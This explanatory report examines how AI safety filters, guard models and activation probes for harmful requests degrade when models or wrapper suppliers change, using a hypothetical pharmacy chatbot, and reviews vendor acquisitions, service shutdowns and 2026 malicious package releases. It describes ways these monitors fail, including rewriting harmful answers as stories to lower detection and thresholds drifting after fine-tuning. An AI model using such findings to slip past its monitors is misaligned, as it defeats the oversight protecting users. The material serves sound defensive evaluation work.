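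All nine guard models judged the same texts, yet some were much steadier than others, so the share of harmful answers can't be the whole explanation. WildGuard's F1 ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, while one version of Aegis-Guard ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Liu and colleagues point out that WildGuard was trained on answers from many models and Aegis-Guard only on answers from Mistral. Two HarmBench classifiers were also fairly steady, but their developers had validated them on this same test set.

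The guard models' confidence was also less reliable on some models' answers than on others'. Llama Guard 2's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points on Qwen's answers and 39 on Zephyr's, which matters if the pharmacy escalates only low-confidence cases.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) did include answers from successive model versions. Its eight models included Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 and two versions of Mistral 7B. Five guard models judged each answer twice, once with the user's question alone and once with retrieved documents added to the question. The two verdicts differed 8.4% of the time on average.

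How often a guard model's verdict changed depended on which model had written the answer. Answers from Gemma 7B produced the fewest changes for Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most for gpt-oss-20b, so a deployer can't assume that a new version that suits one filter will suit another. However, She and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, and a guard model that was wrong both times counted as consistent.

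Writing style alone can affect a filter. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in three styles. People who labelled the rewritten answers almost always agreed with the original labels, so the harm had stayed the same. The storytelling style caused the most trouble:

| Guard model | Detection rate, original | Detection rate, as a story | False-positive rate, original | False-positive rate, as a story |
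|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 12% | 18% |

Three of the guard models missed more harmful answers, while Llama Guard 3 flagged more harmless ones. Bullet points slightly improved every guard model's accuracy. The test had only 50 harmful answers, so each counts for 2 percentage points, and WildGuard's drop amounts to five answers. A new model version is also unlikely to turn every reply into a story, but these results show that a filter can get worse even when the harm in the text hasn't changed.

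A different threshold might recover some of the lost detection. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a rival guard model, found that Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking texts. At a fixed threshold, though, its F1 was lower than the new model's on two sets of prompts.

Switching to a better model may have only a modest effect on a filter's accuracy. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a guard model for finance, medicine and law, and tests the effect of training it on answers from a larger and newer Mistral model instead of an older one. F1 rose from 0.93 to 0.95 on the paper's own test, with most of the gain in medicine, and fell slightly on public tests. The experiment changed the training answers and kept the test answers the same, whereas a deployer keeps the same filter and the answers it checks change. Still, the result suggests that matching a filter to the model it checks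 can raise F1 by a few points.

A new model version may affect some output filters less than expected because they rely heavily on the user's question. Liu and colleagues replaced the model's answer with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank answer an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe question, but only 16% after an unsafe one. A filter like this works partly as an input filter, so it is also less likely to flag a dangerous dose that a new version gives in answer to an innocent question about ibuprofen.

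## Do detectors that read a model's internal states survive updates?

A model update can disrupt an activation probe more directly than it can disrupt a text filter, because the probe reads numbers that the model computes. After an update, an unchanged probe can give the same message a different score. In tests on real updates, most probes still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, but many flagged far more or far fewer prompts than before.

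### From hidden state to flag

Suppose the pharmacy runs an open-weight model on its own servers and attaches a probe for dangerous requests. From one layer it takes the hidden state *h*, a list of about 4,000 numbers in a model with 8 billion parameters, either at the last token or averaged over the whole message. With its learned weights *w* and constant *b*, it then computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

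and flags the message if the score reaches the threshold *T*.

A hypothetical probe that reads only two numbers illustrates what an update can do. Its weights are 2 and −1, its constant is −1 and its threshold is 2.

| Model version | Hidden state of the same message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 | Passes |
| Update A | (2.0, 1.5) | 4.0 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.5 | Passes |
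| Update B | (1.8, 0.5) | 3.6 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.1 | Flagged |

Update A moves the hidden state almost four times as far as update B, but its two changes cancel out in the probe's score. The size of the change in the hidden state is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

### Why AUROC can miss the problem

If an update adds the same constant *c* to every score, the messages keep their order and AUROC stays the same, as in the pharmacy's earlier filter test. But if the threshold stays at *T*, the probe now flags every harmless message whose old score was at least *T* − *c*.

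In the table's example, harmless scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and harmful scores follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 2.33.

| Added to every score | AUROC | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| +1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |

The second row shows over-blocking and the third shows under-blocking. A deployer who checked only AUROC after the update would see no difference between them.

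### Quantisation does little damage, fine-tuning much more

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and then changed the models while leaving the probes alone. There were four kinds of probe:

- one for harmful requests
- one for personal information
- one for telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them
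- one for high-stakes situations, which used artificial examples

Some of the updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Others used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A deployer can keep the extra weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA does the same kind of training on a quantised model. Duan counted each combination of model, probe type, update, layer and training run as one test cell, and completed 2,520 of them.

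| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (several methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The number of cells overstates the size of the study. Duan's main comparison used only four separately trained fine-tunes per model, and merging made almost no difference, so the third row nearly duplicates the second. The cells also cover six layers, while a deployer would normally use the one that works best.

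Still, fine-tuning degrades probes much more than quantisation does, and another team has found the same. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 256 or 512 examples about refusing requests. The AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average. Quantisation alone reduced it by less than 0.005 on the larger model and by up to 0.036 on the smaller one. Duan suggests that the difference arises because quantisation methods are designed to preserve a model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it.

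Privacy probes were the most fragile in Duan's tests. Their AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the probes that separated unsafe requests from safe look-alikes. The privacy probes also started with the lowest median AUROC, 0.85, and some of the fine-tunes retrained how the model handles personal data. If the pharmacy fine-tuned its model to remove patients' details from its replies, a probe that detects those details would be the first to retest.

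Duan also measured the detection rate with the threshold reset after each update to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. The detection rate of the harmful-request probes still fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Part of the damage was therefore that the probes got worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones, which no choice of threshold could fix. The figure is rough because each test set had only about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to one or two prompts.

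The updated models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless text, but the old probes' weights no longer lined up with it. When Duan trained new probes on updated models in 42 of the cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

### What happened at a fixed threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how many harmless prompts an unchanged threshold flags after an update, which Duan's results don't show. They studied 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe on the older model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then used the same probe and threshold on the newer model. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which gave 18 results in total. The false-positive rate at least doubled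 in ten of them, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven.

The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral 7B went from a base model, which continues text, to a version trained to follow instructions. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. On the pharmacy's 999,000 harmless requests a day, false flags would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000. The detection rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, so the probe would catch about 400 more of the day's 1,000 harmful requests. But at one minute per flag, the pharmacy would need about 316 reviewers instead of 22.

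The pharmacy is unlikely to make that change, because few companies would have their customers use a base model. Shire and Kim's four updates from one released instruction-following model to the next are a better guide to what a deployer would face.

| Update | New false-positive rate, as a multiple of the old | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
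| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

The Mistral update is the most worrying, because the probe's detection rate halved while its AUROC hardly changed. At the pharmacy, the probe would catch 365 harmful requests a day instead of 738, and raise about 550 false flags instead of about 10,000. The review queue would shrink by more than 90%, which staff could easily mistake for an improvement.

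It was the only clear case of under-blocking among the 18 main results, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The direction of the change may also depend on how the probe reads the model. The Llama and Qwen updates changed the default text that the chat format adds to each conversation. When Shire and Kim read the hidden state at the last position instead of averaging over the user's message, and reselected the layer, both updates produced under-blocking.

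The other five updates in this group were successive training stages of two models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. The step from the OLMo 2 base model to its first fine-tuned version raised the false-positive rate almost sixfold. The remaining four steps changed it by less than a quarter. Changing only the hardware had even less effect. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two kinds of NVIDIA chip, the hidden states differed slightly, but the false-positive rate changed by at most about 0.3% of its value.

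Training a model to be safer can raise a probe's false-positive rate more than ordinary training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and, separately, on a safety dataset. After only 25 steps of safety training, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was about 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general training. They think safety training moves harmless prompts towards what the probe classifies as harmful, but they did only one training run with each dataset and do not claim to have shown the cause.

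A check based on AUROC would have missed nearly all of these changes in the false-positive rate. Across the layers of the first group of updates, a rule built from Duan's criteria caught only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved. An estimate based on the average and spread of the scores of harmless prompts caught 92%, and raised a false alarm in about 10% of the undamaged cases.

The two studies also found different drops in AUROC. Duan's probes lost a median of 0.037 after LoRA fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim's lost about 0.009. Shire and Kim don't explain the difference. They used the best layer and averaged over the whole prompt, whereas Duan included six layers and read only the last token. Either choice could have contributed, as could the different models and training data. A deployer should therefore measure both AUROC and the false-positive rate on its own model.

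### Resetting the threshold

The cheapest repair keeps the probe and changes only the threshold. The pharmacy would

1. store 1,000 harmless prompts typical of its customers,
2. run them through the updated model and score them with the old probe, and
3. set the new threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that 1% of the prompts reach it.

This repair needs no new labels, because the pharmacy already knows the stored prompts are harmless. In the nine results Shire and Kim report for it, the repair brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

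The reset does not always restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral update that caused the largest rise, the probe with the reset caught 35% of harmful prompts on one dataset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% on the other, down from 71%. In the remaining seven results, the detection rate stayed close to its old level or rose.

A threshold that depends on the ten highest scores is also imprecise. Even if the stored prompts are a fair sample of the pharmacy's traffic, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.7%, or roughly 5,000 to 17,000 false flags a day. More stored prompts would narrow the range.

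If the prompts are not a fair sample, the error can be much larger. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one public test set. With the model unchanged, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. The pharmacy's stored prompts should include alarming but legitimate questions, such as one from a parent whose child has swallowed too many tablets.

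Recent traffic is an unreliable substitute for stored prompts because it contains an unknown number of harmful requests. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the same share of traffic above the threshold before and after an update. It worked well when the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%, but when that share rose to 5% after the update, the method raised the threshold too far and the detection rate fell to between 21% and 32%.

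### Realigning the hidden states

Resetting the threshold can't help if the probe has started to rank messages badly. Realignment tries to translate the new model's hidden states back into the form that the probe learned. The deployer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and finds a matrix *A* that turns each new hidden state into something close to the old one. The probe then computes

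score = *w* · (*A h*<sub>new</sub>) + *b*

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but Duan reports much better results for the worst-affected probes. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought their AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Using random matrices instead made the probes worse, so the improvement came from matching the two models' states.

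Realignment restores the ranking but may leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix in 27 cases, drawn from their public updates and their own fine-tunes. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case with one method, and in 13 with the other, which allows only rotations and reflections. A deployer who realigns a probe still has to check the false-positive rate and may need to reset the threshold.

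Both repairs happen after an update. Bakker and Louizos instead designed a probe that depends less on the raw values of the hidden states. It uses the angles between a message's hidden states and those of a fixed set of reference texts, taking all the monitored layers together. Fine-tuning lowered these probes' AUROC by at most 0.042 on the smaller Qwen2.5 model and 0.012 on the larger one, less than half the drop for ordinary probes.

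An angle-based probe can even work on an unrelated model. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the probes did no better than chance, although the two models' hidden states have the same length. The angle-based probes did much better, but not reliably. On one safety test, their AUROC averaged 0.86 on models from the original group and 0.58 on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The second figure is very uncertain because that model gave so few unsafe answers.

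### Can a one-degree shift disable a probe?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained probes on hidden states from two Qwen models to recognise toxic comments, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. They then added random noise to the hidden states instead of updating the models. A shift that they describe as 2% of the length of the hidden state, or about one degree, cut AUROC to roughly 0.50, no better than guessing. The probe's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes came with high confidence. They conclude that deployers must retrain safety classifiers with every model update.

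However, the shift was much larger than one degree. The paper's formula scales the hidden state, a list of 896 numbers, to length 1, then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each number separately. The combined length of the noise is about 0.02 × √896, or 60% of the hidden state's length, which is enough to turn the hidden state by about 31 degrees.

Real updates can move hidden states considerably with little effect on a probe's performance. Tsatsos tested probes on four base models and eight models trained from them. Four of the eight were distilled, meaning they were trained on answers written by a stronger model. In a preliminary run, distillation turned the hidden states of typical prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees. Yet on the main test set, the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.011 on the distilled models.

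The difference probably arises because Sahoo and colleagues gave each text its own random noise, which scrambles the order of the scores. A real update changes the same weights for every text, so similar texts tend to move together. In about 90% of the 63 cases in Shire and Kim's second group of updates, a change in the average and spread of scores for harmless texts was enough to account for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Changes like these can ruin a threshold while leaving the ranking mostly intact.

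Sahoo and colleagues also report that adding one fixed vector to every hidden state also reduced the probe's performance to near chance. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, because a fixed vector adds nearly the same constant to every score, which should leave AUROC almost unchanged.

They are more careful in their paper's appendix than in its conclusions. They caution there that the simulated drift "may not reflect real model update drift mechanisms", and their list of unknowns begins with how far hidden states move in real production updates. Two later studies, one by Duan and one by Shire and Kim, measured real updates. Fine-tuning seriously damaged detection in many of Duan's experimental cells, but the median loss for the worst kind of update was 0.057, not 0.35 or more. None of Shire and Kim's 18 main results came close to a collapse in AUROC.

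They also claim that instruction-tuned models are about 20% harder to monitor than base models. But they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model to a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned one, so the difference could come from size or something else. Tsatsos compared models of the same size and found the opposite. A new probe trained on the later model did better than the original probe on the base model in all eight cases.

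The advice to retest after every update is still sound, even though the simulation exaggerates the danger. For example, Tsatsos's probes passed on AUROC, yet at their default threshold they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones.

A deployer needs to run the test even when two models have similar internal states. Shire and Kim compared the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B using a standard similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The lowest value at any layer was 0.993, yet the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) argues that two estimates of the same quantity differ because of sampling noise, so a similarity of 0.996 means little unless researchers also report the similarity expected with no change.

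### Who can use a probe?

The pharmacy can't run a probe on a closed model such as Gemini or Claude, retest one or reset its threshold, because it has no access to the model's hidden states. The model's builder can do all of this. Shire and Kim cite work by Google researchers that informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Google can test such a probe on a new model before release, but its customers can't check whether the threshold still gives the intended false-positive rate.

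For outside suppliers, then, probes are mostly relevant to open-weight models, which usually change only when somebody chooses to update them. If the pharmacy runs the model itself, nothing changes until its own engineers install a new version, quantise the model or fine-tune it. They can keep the old weights, which realignment requires, and run the stored prompts before any customer uses the new model. Shire and Kim assume in their study that a new model arrives without the deployer scheduling it, but they make no claim about any deployed system.

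That assumption is more realistic when a hosting company runs the model. The host may quantise it to save money, and *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* describes serving models at 4-bit precision as standard practice. A probe trained on the original weights will then be running on a slightly different model from the first day. Duan's results suggest this is usually harmless, but Duan measured AUROC, not the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. The pharmacy would need the host to return the hidden states or run the probe for it, and to tell it when the weights change.

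## Who supplies wrappers, and what if the wrapper changes?

A deployer has to monitor the wrapper as well as the model, because the wrapper's supplier can retrain it, sell it or shut it down even when the model stays the same. OpenAI warns customers that it will keep upgrading its moderation model. Google will close Perspective API on December 31, 2026, and the developers of LLM Guard, a popular open-source wrapper, have stopped maintaining it.

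### The suppliers

Independent vendors sell filters that work with many companies' models. AI Security Gateway's *Changelog 2026.3.1* lists Enkrypt AI, Dynamo AI and Fiddler AI among the services the gateway can call. It calls them in parallel, so running several filters takes only as long as running the slowest one. Another vendor, Clavata, lets customers write their own policies and test them on real data, and its filter connects to NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Clavata criticises other hosted filters and open-source models for their fixed, opaque definitions of harm. This criticism applies to Llama Guard 3's fixed list of hazards, but not to gpt-oss-safeguard, which uses the deployer's own policy.

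Since 2024, large security companies have bought or agreed to buy several independent vendors:

- Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, and Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) gives September 24, 2024 as the date of completion. Cisco gives October on another page, where it describes the company's technology as the core of its AI Defense product.
- Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI, the maker of LLM Guard, on July 22, 2025. In May 2026 it also completed the purchase of Portkey, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Securing and Governing AI Agents At Scale Through A Unified AI Gateway* (2026). Both go into its Prisma AIRS platform.
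- F5 (2025) announced on September 29, 2025 that it had completed its purchase of CalypsoAI, and launched F5 AI Guardrails at the same time. Frontier Enterprise's *F5 wraps up US$180M acquisition of CalypsoAI* gives the price.
- Check Point announced a deal to buy Lakera, whose filter Dropbox uses.

Cloud platforms, including AWS, Microsoft and the data company Snowflake, sell filters alongside the models or data they host. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Guardrails (General availability)* (2026) describes protection against prompt injection and jailbreaks for Cortex Code, the company's own coding tool.

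Several model builders, including Meta, IBM and Alibaba, release downloadable guard models. Open-source projects such as NeMo Guardrails and the Guardrails AI library supply the code that runs the checks. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, calling the toolkit is much like calling the model directly, so a developer can add it with few changes to existing code. Some suppliers belong to more than one group, such as NVIDIA, which builds models, releases guard models and runs an open-source project.

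### How independent is the supplier?

Suppliers and researchers mean different things by independence. F5 means that its wrapper isn't tied to any one model or hosting company. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) want tools for measuring harmful text to be open source, free of vendor control, and separate from whatever they evaluate. A commercial filter that meets F5's definition could easily fall short of these requirements.

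If the supplier also sells the underlying model, one company decides when both change. OpenAI can return moderation scores in the same response as the model's answer, which saves the deployer a second request. But a pharmacy that relied on this would have to rebuild its check if it moved to Gemini. OpenAI also has some commercial reason not to flag its own models' answers too often, although there is no evidence that this has affected the scores. However, a model's developer can adjust its filter to a new model before releasing it, which an outside supplier usually can't do.

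A cloud platform earns money whichever hosted model a customer picks, so it has less reason to be lenient towards a particular one. But Amazon and Microsoft also build their own models, and a filter that is part of their cloud gives customers another reason to stay.

An independent vendor is usually paid by the deployer whose product it checks. The pharmacy's managers will soon hear about false positives, because customers complain when the chatbot refuses a harmless question. They may never hear about a wrong dose that the filter missed. A vendor that wants to renew its contract therefore has a reason to flag too little. Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a similar problem. The pharmacy has its own reasons to want a good filter, since a child's overdose would be a disaster for it too, but it can only reward accuracy that it can measure.

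Some companies that test AI systems have also lost their independence. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose software finds security problems in AI systems, and planned to build the software into its platform for agents, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Red Hat bought Chatterbox Labs, which tests guardrails. Chatterbox co-founder Stuart Battersby warned at the time against letting safety "become a proprietary black box" and promised to bring the company's tests to the open-source community. Red Hat belongs to IBM, whose Granite Guardian models are among the guardrails that a customer might want to test, so open tests that outsiders can repeat would help.

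Harvey, a deployer that sells AI agents to law firms, bought Guardrails AI, whose team now works on Harvey's own products (Harvey, 2026). According to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Raises $550m at $15.5bn Val, Buys Guardrails AI*, Harvey had also recently introduced its first open-weight model with its own additional training. If Harvey uses that model in its agents, the same company will train the model, deploy it and check its work.

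### OpenAI's moving scores

OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously, and warns that policies based on the model's scores "may need recalibration over time". The warning applies to any deployer that sets its own threshold instead of using OpenAI's yes-or-no flag. The flag can also change, since the same model produces it.

The warning may seem to conflict with an earlier promise in OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". It introduced the current type of model, built on GPT-4o, and described the scores as calibrated, meaning they match the probability of a violation.

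Replacing a wrapper's model can change which messages the wrapper blocks, even if both models' scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose the old model gives 100 messages a score of 0.5, and 50 of them are harmful. A better model might give half of the messages 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

| Model | Messages at each score | Harmful messages among them | Blocked with a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
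| Old | 100 at 0.5 | 50 | 0 |
| New | 50 at 0.9 | 45 | 50 |
| New | 50 at 0.1 | 5 | 0 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, and the new one is better at finding harm. But a deployer that kept its threshold at 0.6 would go from blocking none of these messages to blocking half. Recalibration here means choosing the threshold again, even though the scores are already well calibrated.

An upgrade can also add categories. The 2024 model added two, for advice on illicit acts and on violent illicit acts. A wrapper like Mozilla.ai's, which blocks a message if any category scores above 0.5, would then also block messages that exceed 0.5 in either new category. OpenAI tested the upgrade in 40 languages and reported that its accuracy measure rose 42% on average but 6.4-fold in Telugu, so a deployer with customers in several countries could need different adjustments for different languages.

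Deployers can avoid some of these surprises by choosing a dated version of a model. OpenAI offers one, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, although Hartmann and colleagues criticise the company for offering only "omni-moderation-latest", which may point to a different model over time. Mozilla.ai's wrapper uses the "latest" name unless the deployer chooses otherwise, so its users get upgrades by default.

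A supplier can also retire a dated version. OpenAI shut down its older text-moderation models on October 27, 2025, but Mozilla.ai still lists one of them as a supported choice. A deployer that selected it would get an error, and if its software lets messages through when a check fails, they would go unchecked.

### Perspective API

Perspective API changed much more while keeping the same name. Jigsaw offered it for free, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. The *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and each user chose a threshold.

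Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They found that Jigsaw retrained its model without offering fixed versions or a changelog. Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group, and said it could not announce every update even there. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain, because people invent new slurs and coded insults, but users could not keep the old version or find out exactly when the new one arrived.

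Hartmann and colleagues recount that in 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues took the RealToxicityPrompts set, which had been labelled by Perspective, and rescored it with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, although the text was the same.

The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used set of tests. A company that used this ranking to pick the least toxic model could have chosen differently depending on the date of the scoring.

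The later version of Perspective may have stopped flagging thousands of harmless prompts, or it may have started to miss toxic ones. The 49% drop alone doesn't show which, and people would have to read the prompts to find out. Either way, the effect could have been large for a publisher that kept the same threshold. A moderator who saw half as many flagged comments might easily have thought that readers had become more polite, when only the software had changed.

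Users couldn't see Perspective being retrained, and its documentation didn't mention that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text. An insult near the end of a long comment would not have affected the score. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw published more about its model than most of its commercial competitors did. The long list of known faults may therefore partly reflect how much outsiders were able to study.

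Some language-model developers also used Perspective both to filter their training data and to grade the finished models, so the grading was not independent of the filtering. Perspective flagged African-American English too often, so filtering removed a disproportionate amount of it. Grading with Perspective could not reveal this loss because the tool made the same mistake again. A wrapper and a model from unrelated companies could share a blind spot in this way if both learned from the same labels.

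The service is now closing, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. It cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and notes that similar tools exist. Jigsaw has accepted no new requests for access or higher usage limits since February 2026.

None of the replacements is equivalent. According to Hartmann and colleagues:

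- Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. It learned from data that Jigsaw published for public competitions, so it also learned Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.
- OpenAI's moderation service has fixed categories and, like Perspective, depends on one company's decision to keep offering it for free.
- Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can read a definition of harm from a prompt. But deployers then have to write that definition well, and few of them keep careful records of changes to it.

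A publisher that switches services needs a new threshold, because a score of 0.7 on one service does not mean the same as 0.7 on another. The easiest way to find it is to score the same comments with both services, which will be impossible after December 31. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which researchers and publishers can compare with a replacement's scores. But the release contains only scores and identifiers, and some of the original texts may no longer be available.

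### Is open source safer?

A deployer can keep a copy of an open-source wrapper that nobody else can retrain or switch off, but the copy can become outdated. This happened with LLM Guard, which Cankurt's *LLM Guard* describes as a set of 15 checks for prompts and 20 for replies that works with any language model. Its last release was in May 2025, two months before Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of the tool's maintainer, Protect AI. Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived* reports that Protect AI archived the project on July 9, 2026. The software still installs, but no one at Protect AI will fix its faults or retrain its classifiers.

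Ben writes for Grepture, which sells a competing product, so he has an interest in making the situation sound urgent, but his example is convincing. LLM Guard checks text for passwords and access keys, which it recognises by their format. When a company introduces a new format, LLM Guard will miss keys in that format until someone updates the code.

Many people still use old classifiers. Protect AI's *LLM Security* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists about 293,000 downloads for a prompt-injection detector that the company last updated in May 2024. Attackers have had more than two years to find messages it misses, and anyone can download it to test attacks on it.

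LLM Guard's MIT licence allows others to continue the work. PyPI's *llm guardrails maintained* appears to describe a fork, a separate version built on the old code. The fork supports newer versions of Python and adds a check for threats to agents. A deployer would still need to decide whether to trust its new maintainers.

Cankurt recommends that new users choose NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI instead. But Guardrails AI has been changing too. In version 0.11.0, the company began closing its private registry, from which users installed individual checks, and the servers that ran some of the checks' models. It moved the checks to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, but users who relied on the servers have to run the models themselves. The company set August 6, 2026 as the cutoff, while AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI* gives August 25, so the company may have extended the deadline.

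Harvey announced its purchase on September 9. In the announcement, it said the open-source library had more than 250,000 downloads a month but did not say who would maintain it. The code is still available, and Harvey may well keep supporting it, but a deployer would want to know who will maintain it before choosing a wrapper for the next five years.

Open-source code can also depend on models or services that are less open. Mozilla.ai's wrapper calls OpenAI's proprietary classifier. Guardrails AI's toxicity check uses Detoxify, according to TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway. A publisher that left Jigsaw's Perspective for Guardrails AI could therefore end up with a classifier trained on Jigsaw's data.

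New versions of downloadable models can also break a wrapper. The first Prompt Guard could label a text as an "injection". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that Prompt Guard 2 drops this label and uses only "benign" and "malicious". If the pharmacy's code blocked only messages labeled "injection", it would block nothing after the upgrade, even if the new model detected every attack. The pharmacy could avoid this by keeping the first version, which is still available and has about 4.5 million downloads, according to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*.

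| | Open-source wrapper that the deployer runs | Hosted wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Anyone can read the code, and often download the model, but the training data may be secret | Deployers see scores and documentation |
| Version pinning | A deployer can keep one copy indefinitely | Possible only if the supplier offers dated versions, and only until it retires them |
| Maintenance | The deployer has to install updates, and the project may stop producing them | The supplier installs updates, including ones the deployer doesn't want |
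| Licence terms | MIT allows anyone to continue an abandoned project; Meta approves access to Prompt Guard and uses its own licence | The contract sets the terms, and access ends with the service |
| Support | Often volunteers, unless the deployer pays someone | Often part of a paid contract; a free service may offer little |

A small company without security engineers may still be better off with a hosted wrapper, because the supplier will respond to new attacks. An unwanted update is probably less dangerous than a filter that nobody updates. A hospital or bank with its own engineers can more easily run a fixed copy and decide when to replace it.

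### Malicious releases

Deployers that install every update automatically also risk installing a malicious one. In 2026 attackers published malicious versions of two packages that many companies use to run or connect wrappers.

The first was LiteLLM, the open-source gateway. On March 24, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI. Anyone who installed them had to assume that attackers had every password and access key on the machine, and replace them all. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were online for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives times almost three hours apart. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check whether they were affected.

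LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions while it investigated, and released a clean one by March 30. Companies that used its official ready-made image were unaffected because the image specifies exact versions of the packages it needs. Companies that had set their own systems to use a specific earlier version were also unaffected.

On May 11, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI's main package. Security researchers noticed it within about two hours, according to *CVE-2026-45758*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Guardrails AI found no evidence that data had left through its own systems, but that doesn't rule out data loss from customers' machines. The company told everyone who had installed the version to replace their credentials and check their accounts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

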